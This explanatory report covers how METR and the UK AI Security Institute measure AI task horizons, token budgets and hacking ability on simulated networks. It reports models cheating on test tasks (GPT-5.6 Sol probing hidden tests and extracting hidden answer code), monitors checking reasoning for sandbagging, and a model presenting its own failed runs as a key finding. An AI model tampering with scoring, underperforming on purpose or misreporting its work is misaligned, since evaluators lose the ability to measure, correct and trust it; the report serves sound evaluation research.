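METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a second on 7 November. OpenAI later told METR to treat the second as final. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Much of the two weeks therefore went into learning how the model behaved, and the main runs had to fit into the last few days.

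The new model scored slightly higher than GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was 26 minutes. The result also fell between the predictions of two trends METR had published earlier, one with horizons doubling every seven months and a more recent one with horizons doubling every four. If METR had handled this model unusually badly, the score would probably have fallen below both predictions. But a steady trend can't rule out an error that affects every model equally, so METR also needed to test its own set-up.

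### What the checks found

| Version of the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes together | About 5 h 15 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks | Under 1 h |
| Best result by any agent on each task | About 10 h |

METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget to that point, because its scaffold used more tokens per action with the interface available for this model. To find out whether an even larger budget would help, METR calculated what the time horizon would have been with smaller budgets, counting any run unfinished at the limit as a failure. The model made productive use of its tokens, but the gain beyond 5 million was modest. This check needs no new runs, but it covers only longer runs with the same scaffold,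 not other ways to use the tokens, such as making many attempts and keeping the best.

The choice of scaffold could have made the assessment too low. OpenAI had built the model to condense its working history as it approached the limit of what it could take in, and reported seeing it work on tasks for more than 24 hours. METR therefore tried OpenAI's Codex software and a simple scaffold that condensed the history automatically. Both seemed to do worse than METR's standard scaffold, and Codex did much worse. METR suspected that Codex suited a different style of work from METR's test tasks.

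This makes it unlikely that METR had overlooked an easy gain that any OpenAI customer would get. It is weaker evidence about what the best possible scaffold could do, since METR had put far more work into its own scaffold than into the condensing one. The Codex result also shows that a less experienced assessor who simply used the developer's product would have reported less than half of METR's figure.

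METR next looked for faults in the tasks. It read failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or that assumed tools the agent didn't have. Removing them raised the horizon by about 28%. It raised GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two models' horizons didn't change. METR warned that this procedure is biased upwards because it had only investigated failures. Looking only at failures would miss faults that help a model pass a task.

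Cheating had a larger effect. A monitor built on GPT-5 checked 385 runs and flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed that the model had cheated in 14 of them. METR scored those 14 as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon by about 40%, even though they were only about 4% of the runs. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating in earlier tests.

With both changes together, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered this "still far from concerning". The figure is deliberately generous, since a model that tampers with the scoring hasn't done the task.

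METR also checked that its tasks were hard enough to measure a much better model. It took the best result that any agent had achieved on each task and calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent with all of those results. That horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. No real agent would be lucky on every task, so the true limit of the test was lower, but the tasks could still have measured a longer horizon than 2 hours 42 minutes.

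Two longer projects, which METR graded by hand, gave similar results. One was a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text-based adventure game. METR estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model and its earlier checkpoint failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5's. If the horizon were six hours and the curve had the same slope, ten straight failures would happen only about 4% of the time. The real probability is higher, because repeated attempts at one task tend to fail together, so the failures are only modest evidence against a large underestimate.

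### Reading the model's reasoning

METR also had to consider sandbagging, because it expected that the model could easily recognise METR's tests. It used the GPT-5 monitor and human reviewers to examine 81 transcripts that showed the model's private reasoning. The monitor flagged seven runs as possible sandbagging, and the reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

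Only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from METR's AI research problems, and 11 of those were from the early checkpoint. The other 50 came from tests of behavior such as blackmailing someone or planning to subvert its overseers. A model has less reason to hide its programming ability in those tests. METR called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like. It put more weight on the agreement between its score, other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations, and on the fact that current models are bad at hiding complicated reasoning.

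METR had done much the same with GPT-5 three months earlier. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. METR found passages of non-standard language in both models' reasoning, which make this kind of review less reliable.

None of METR's checks involved fine-tuning, which was the most reliable way to recover hidden skills in the experiments with locked models. The omission matters less for the two dangers METR was assessing, since a model that had escaped human control would have to find a way to fine-tune itself. It would matter a lot for misuse by someone who had stolen the weights.

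### What OpenAI had to vouch for

Some possible errors were beyond anything METR could test in two weeks, so it asked OpenAI about them. It sent a list of questions on 5 November and had answers to the most critical ones five days later. It had first used such a list with GPT-5. OpenAI gave several assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
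- It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.
- It had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- The capabilities METR had measured were consistent with the increase in training compute.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. The assurance about techniques is the most relevant to under-elicitation. OpenAI's staff had worked with the model for longer and knew how they had trained it. If they knew a technique that would double the score, METR could learn more by asking than by spending another week on scaffolds. A false answer would also embarrass OpenAI if it were discovered later.

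But the assurance covers only what OpenAI already knew, not techniques that outsiders discover after release, and "drastically" does not rule out several moderate improvements that add up. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of OpenAI's review, but it asked readers not to treat the assessment as "robust formal oversight".

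### The forecast for April 2026

Developers may use a model internally long before they release it, so METR wanted its conclusion to cover the models OpenAI would build next. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating a plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR then projected each sample forward, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.

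METR believed that most reasonable versions of this projection would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour model would not be capable enough to pose either danger. It would still fail at least half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a Flash game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, so it would also often fail at day-long jobs.

If this forecast scales with its starting point, removing the faulty tasks raises it from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 17 hours, which is still under 20. Also counting the cheating as success would raise it to about 26 hours. METR's conclusion therefore holds under the first correction, which is the more reasonable one, but the margin is smaller than comparing 2 hours 42 minutes with 20 hours suggests.

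METR's later results for OpenAI models stayed below the forecast. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 had a horizon of about 5.7 hours, or 13 hours with cheating counted as success, according to Smith, writing for an AI-assisted news site. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours in June by METR's standard method. If OpenAI had that model internally 60 days earlier, the model would fall right at the end of the forecast period. But METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it treated cheating, so the 11.3-hour figure is unreliable.

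The comparison is also not quite like for like, because METR (2026) had enlarged its set of tasks in January from 170 to 228, more than doubling the number that take eight hours or longer, and corrected a statistical mistake in March. A forecast also passes easily when later results only have to stay below its 97.5th percentile. At most, the later results show that METR had not badly underestimated how fast OpenAI's models would improve.

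The forecast also depends on how time horizons relate to task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Models therefore needed little added ability to move from 2-minute to 30-minute horizons, so growth rates that include that period may be too high for longer tasks, which would make METR's forecast more cautious.

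Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's reasoning about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on models staying below 20 hours, so it can't be reused for these models.

### Whether the elicitation gap has shrunk

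METR's small corrections fit a broader argument that testers now miss less than they used to. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, where the models can practise with the same kinds of tools that testers give them. They can also learn to check their work and recover from errors, habits that testers once had to draw out with scaffolds. A few days of work on scaffolds made a large difference to o1-preview's performance in 2024, but in 2025 neither alternative scaffold improved on METR's standard one.

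Testers might also use this argument to set an upper limit on a model's ability at tasks that are hard to check, which developers can't train models on as easily. They can assume the model does as well on these tasks as on the ones it was trained on. This probably overstates its ability, so if that level of ability still wouldn't be dangerous, testers don't need to know exactly how much their tests missed.

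This is fairly convincing for software tasks of ordinary length and cost. But training only draws out what a model can do with roughly the computing budget used in training, and someone who uses far more computing per task may get further. There are also recent counterexamples, such as the gains by GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games and by Claude Opus 4.6 in writing programs for AI chips. The second is checkable programming work, where training should have left the least untapped ability. The gap seems to be smaller on average than in 2024, but an assessor can't assume that it is small for any particular test.

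### Test scores and messy work

METR also saw little reason to worry about a moderate underestimate because models had usually done worse in real work than their benchmark scores suggested. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, models had horizons of about an hour, but METR found that they gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity gain, even on short tasks.

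By this argument, AI can make AI researchers ten times faster only if they spend no more than a tenth of the original time on the work. In at least some areas, reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes longer than that. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require almost full automation, with very little checking. A model that fails a fifth of its day-long tasks isn't reliable enough for that. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because police and fraud investigators would be trying to stop the model.

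The gap between benchmarks and real work still existed a year later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

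Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an October round of the same project used 11 tasks. The leading models scored 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of that work. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. But Fable 5.1 was already good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

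In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra under-elicited other AI models. It had to run a pilot experiment on them, and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these unanswered runs as a key finding about what the models could do.

METR found a similar weakness in November 2026. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology commentator Ramez Naam tried to measure the wider gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work and 41 times those in Google's. The benchmark estimates come from converting another index into METR's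 units, which may account for part of the ratio.

Poor results in messy work are only partly reassuring, because weak elicitation could also have caused them. A vending-machine agent gets a small fraction of the engineering effort that goes into a commercial coding product, and better tools might fix many of its errors. METR's argument holds as long as real work stays hard for models, whatever the reason, but a new scaffold or a round of training could quickly change that. The argument also applies less to misuse, where one success among many failures can be enough.

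### Beyond software

METR's checks covered software engineering, machine learning and some hacking, but models' abilities differ greatly between fields. METR (2026) found that horizons are similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It attributed this partly to poor perception, a lack of ability that a scaffold can't easily fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

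In other fields, a low score may come from the test set-up. Developers do much of their training on programming, and METR has spent years improving its scaffold there, so programming is probably the field where better elicitation would add the least. SecureBio's biology tests ran into refusals, which none of METR's checks would have detected. The token check applies especially poorly to other fields, because on some hacking tasks larger token budgets keep helping far beyond the point where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max levelled off.

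An assessor in another field could still copy the method, since the token check needs no new runs and the search for faulty tasks needs only transcripts. But METR already had 170 tasks that people had timed, a scaffold it knew well and a series of earlier models to compare with. An assessor who has to put all of that together during the access window would have little time left to check whether the score is too low.

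## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger computing budgets

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little on METR's software tasks from using more than 5 million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute found that other models released in the same month kept improving on hacking tasks up to 50 million tokens. The institute published that result in March 2026 and has since tested large budgets on mathematics, software, medicine and general knowledge. How much models gain depends heavily on the kind of task.

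### How a token limit turns into a failure

An attempt that reaches the token limit scores zero, however close it was to success. Suppose testers make N attempts, and attempt i succeeds after using kᵢ tokens (if it fails, kᵢ is infinite). The score at a budget of b tokens is

S(b) = (number of attempts with kᵢ ≤ b) / N

The score S(b) never falls as the budget b grows. Testers can therefore work out the score for every smaller budget from attempts at the largest one, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they have measured only part of what the model can do with that scaffold.

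A model uses up its token budget faster than the length of the transcript suggests, because it rereads the whole transcript at every turn and UK AISI counts every token it reads or writes. If each command and its output add 2,000 tokens, 50 turns produce a transcript of 100,000 tokens but use about 2.5 million, which was UK AISI's usual limit for hacking tasks.

Compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of the transcript, slows this down. In the example, 50 million tokens would allow about 220 turns without compaction and about 750 with compaction at 130,000 tokens, the length UK AISI chose for its later tests. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a comparison of compaction methods for a coding agent, found that the agent read about twice as many tokens per run without compaction as with it. A summary can also leave out something the model needs later, so compaction changes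 more than the length of a run.

### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

For the March study, UK AISI and Irregular each ran older and newer models on some of their private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, 20 times as many as it had given GPT-5 in August 2025. Both used compaction.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models needed a budget increase from 10 million to 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of the institute's tasks. These were harder tasks, which matter most when a developer is deciding whether a model is dangerous.

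The performance of earlier models had usually levelled off quickly as the budget grew, because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. Recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed.

UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore stop while the success rate is still rising, unless it levels off first.

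The study included too few attempts to estimate any model's true success rate precisely. UK AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. But new models gained more than old ones with the same type of scaffold, so that difference probably comes from the models.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Most hacking tasks test one skill at a time. UK AISI also has simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which the model must carry out a whole attack. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from a first foothold to full control of the network. The institute estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute allows the model up to 100 million tokens and records how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes.

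Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The institute later reported that no model had completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, the institute would have recorded no completed attacks, although the step counts would still have shown progress.

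The published results for GPT-5.5 differ. OpenAI's system card gives 1 completed attempt in 10. A week later, UK AISI put the figure at 2 in 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 in 10, without explaining the change. Ten attempts are too few for these differences to mean much, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

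After its first report, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. The rise could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. As with o1-preview, the choice of checkpoint affected the result.

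The average number of steps completed was still rising at 100 million tokens for the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and UK AISI saw the same with GPT-5.5. These scores are therefore lower bounds even on what the models could achieve with the same simple scaffold. In a later analysis, however, UK AISI's researchers found that the newer checkpoint's average had levelled off before 100 million tokens, high but short of all 32 steps, so more tokens alone would probably have added little.

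The simulated attack is also easier than a real one because no defenders respond and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but not that it could break into well-defended ones.

### Mathematics, software and medicine

In June 2026, UK AISI researchers tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. For the paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 (released May 2025) to GPT-5.4 (released March 2026), on five benchmarks. They added existing data from the hacking tasks and The Last Ones, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

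The researchers combined larger token budgets, compaction and repeated submissions. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. In the other half, they only confirmed that they had saved the answer. If the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, the software ended the attempt.

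The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at the new limit, averaged over the six models. Where published budgets vary, it uses the largest. The last column shows the gain in score per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
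| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The models gained only 1.3 points on TerminalBench, with a margin of about one point either way, but the budget grew by little more than a third. If they kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, though the wide margin makes that figure very uncertain. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems, so each is worth more than eight points.

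UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The two figures are consistent because this gain is measured from 1 million tokens, while the other is measured from the largest budget in common use. Most of the gain on software tasks seems to come in the first several million tokens, which fits METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would therefore miss much of it.

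Readers often can't tell where on the curve a published score lies. The researchers looked at 61 publications that described tests on these seven benchmarks, and 42 did not state a token limit.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this gain would not help a real user, because the researchers counted an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks.

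Telling the model whether it was right mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A hacker can see whether an attack worked, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may not find out whether it was right until the experiment is over. When feedback is that slow, a score that depends on feedback after each of 13 guesses is weaker evidence of what a user could achieve.

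Testers can also divide a budget among several shorter attempts and keep the best. Splitting one attempt's token budget among ten raised scores from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the newest models did better on FrontierMath with a single long attempt, so a tester who always splits the budget would understate what those models can do.

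### Where more tokens stop helping

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and do little when it can't. A model that has misjudged a patient's symptoms can't discover this by thinking for longer.

Assessors can also quickly count from existing records how many failed attempts ran out of tokens. If few did, raising the limit will probably not change the score much. When the researchers told models whether they were right, 39% of failed attempts on TerminalBench ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% did, and nearly all the rest ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A different scaffold might still help a stuck model make progress, and the software that ended these attempts may have stopped some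 models that would have found a new idea.

The researchers treated a curve as level if the model gained less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, none of the ten models had levelled off on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and none of the six had on TerminalBench at 10 million. The standard is strict, because a model that gains two points per tenfold increase still counts as improving, even though a tester would learn little by paying for the extra tokens.

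Some models also get stuck in the simulated networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on The Last Ones because it could not get past the harder steps. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. The institute had also made no special effort to draw out this model's full abilities.

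*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides broader evidence of levelling off. It groups published results on four benchmarks by the half-year in which each model came out. In every period, additional tokens brought smaller and smaller gains until scores stopped rising. Newer models could usually benefit from more tokens before their scores levelled off.

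This is limited evidence against UK AISI's findings. Ruiloba Portilla mostly compared different models that used different numbers of tokens, whereas UK AISI gave the same model more tokens. The four benchmarks consist of questions to answer in a single run, with no network to explore and no program to test. The constant gain per doubling that UK AISI found is also a form of diminishing returns, because each doubling adds twice as many tokens as the last, so the two results conflict only where scores stop rising altogether.

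*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, found no benefit from a higher reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 Terra. But that setting used only 12% more tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of large budgets. Combining three runs by majority vote did not help either. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three runs added 4.5 points, which suggests that the model sometimes produced a better answer but could not reliably identify it.

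### How a fixed budget hides progress

If newer models gain more from extra tokens than older models do, a low token limit reduces their scores more and makes them look less improved than they are. A tester who applies the same limit to every model can therefore underestimate how fast models are advancing, even though the comparison seems fair.

UK AISI's own time horizon estimates can understate what models can do, because they use a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute keeps this limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Each time horizon is the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

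UK AISI also has a more practical reason for the limit, which is that without it the latest models solve too many tasks for the institute to calculate a time horizon. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt with the limit, and the sixth in every attempt without it.

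UK AISI later also estimated horizons at 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. At the midpoints of these ranges, the horizon would grow about 17-fold in six months with the larger budget and about fivefold with the smaller one.

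The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is not, because a 14-hour horizon is longer than the longest task in the set and so depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The institute had written in May that it was impossible to calculate horizons without the 2.5-million limit.

UK AISI argues that a fixed token budget should cut off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. For each of 211 METR tasks and 78 hacking tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person takes. The number of tokens rose nearly in proportion to the time. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long one took millions, and a week's work would take billions.

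The relationship is loose, however. Mythos Preview completed tasks of eight hours or more with under 2.5 million tokens, fewer than the pattern would suggest. And 20 times the budget made models' horizons six or seven times longer. If tokens were the only limit, the horizons should have grown about 20-fold, so many failures at 2.5 million tokens must have had other causes.

Newer models gain more from larger computing budgets on some kinds of task, but not all. The June paper measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if each model gains more from a tenfold increase in budget than every model released before it, and about 0 if release date makes no difference. The correlation was 0.94 for hacking and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but only 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each figure except the one for hacking is based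 on only six models. A low budget limit clearly hides progress in hacking, but there is little sign that it does so in medicine.

A low token limit doesn't distort every comparison between models, even in hacking. UK AISI measured how far two downloadable models were behind closed models by matching each with the closed models that performed about as well. The matches were the same at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

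### What a larger test costs in money and time

At the 50-million limit, UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. A test of 100 tasks with ten attempts each would therefore cost

100 × 10 × $10 = $10,000

Even if every attempt cost the maximum, the total would stay below $60,000. Most of Irregular's attempts cost between $1 and $20, and a few of the hardest cost nearly $100. An attempt at The Last Ones using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten cost about $850. These are small sums for a government institute or a large developer.

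These costs are small for many attackers too. If a model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts at Opus 4.6's price, each success would cost about $280. An assessor who stops at 2.5 million tokens to save money is assuming that attackers wouldn't spend a few hundred dollars.

Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. Testing near the lowest point gives a good estimate of an attack's normal cost. It is less suitable for setting an upper bound, because an attacker who wants one particular target may be willing to pay far more than that.

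Time is harder to estimate, because UK AISI has not published how long its attempts take. Its researchers equated 3.3 hours of TerminalBench work with about 7.3 million tokens. At that speed, an attempt that used all 50 million tokens would take about 23 hours, and one that used 100 million nearly two days. The coding agent in *Wait...what was I doing?* typically read about 15 million tokens in 35 minutes. At that agent's speed, the same attempts would take about two and four hours. The actual speed depends on the model, how busy the developer's service is and how long each command takes to run.

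At the slower speed, 1,000 full-length attempts would take about 19 days if the assessor could run 50 at once, but less than a day if all could run at once. The developer sets the limit on simultaneous use. Raising it costs the assessor nothing, since the number of tokens stays the same.

Running more copies can't make a single attempt faster, because each command depends on the result of the previous one. This matters most when access is brief. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and at the slower speed, one 100-million-token attempt would have taken most of that time. If a broken tool had spoiled the attempt, the institute would not have had time to fix the tool and try again.

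Reading 1,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about four weeks of full-time work, though software can pick out those that most need attention. At 50 million tokens, testers are therefore likely to run out of calendar time and staff well before they run out of money.

Cost becomes a bigger constraint at larger computing budgets. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. If costs rose in proportion to token use, 1,000 attempts of that size would cost about $200,000. Each attempt would take between a day and a half and 19 days, depending on the model's speed. At the slower speed, a single attempt would take longer than most of the access windows that outside assessors have had.

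UK AISI is trying to predict the results of long attempts from shorter, cheaper ones. It also wants to find the smallest budget for each test beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. Such predictions would be easy if each doubling of the budget brought the same gain, but early trends don't always continue. If attempts at The Last Ones had stopped at 10 million tokens, none would have completed the attack, leaving no successes to extrapolate from. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps before it stalled.

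## Assessments in 2026 that could not set an upper limit

A larger token budget doesn't help when the test tasks are too easy. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. In June 2026, it tested two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its own tests could not set a usable upper limit for either.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the shortage of hard tasks

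METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on only 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them from AI research, hoping to find an upper bound quickly. If a model fails most of the hardest tasks, testers can skip the easier ones. But Mythos 5 did too well for METR to set an upper bound this way. It generally did better than an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve.

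METR did see weaknesses in Mythos 5, which occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information from Anthropic, and that setting an upper limit through testing alone would require more hard tasks.

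A test stops giving a useful upper limit well before a model passes everything in it. On the curve METR fits to its results, a model that succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks has a time horizon of ten hours. With the slope the curve had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that succeeded at 80% of those tasks would have a horizon of about 57 hours, and one that succeeded at 95% would have a horizon of about 400. Succeeding at three more tasks in every 20 would therefore raise the estimate sevenfold. To estimate the horizon more precisely, testers need tasks long enough that the model often fails them.

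METR's January 2026 task set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people ordinarily differ, models' time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less and that METR had to build longer ones.

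Long tasks are expensive to make. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. An assessor would need 40 people working full time to finish within a ten-day access window.

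Other groups have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on tasks that must be answered without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that time horizons on such tasks could pass seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the task set, so they could only place its horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

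### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to count cheating

METR ran its usual set of software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a score. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

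METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The figures differ so much because METR doesn't know whether the model would have solved the tasks if it had followed the rules. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes it never would have, and counting every one as a success assumes it always would have. If METR caught all the cheating, the estimate for honest work lies between the two. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that left a range from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, but for GPT-5.6 Sol the higher figure is more than 20 times the lower.

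Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. Discarding can also bias the estimate upwards, because if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are the ones it found easier.

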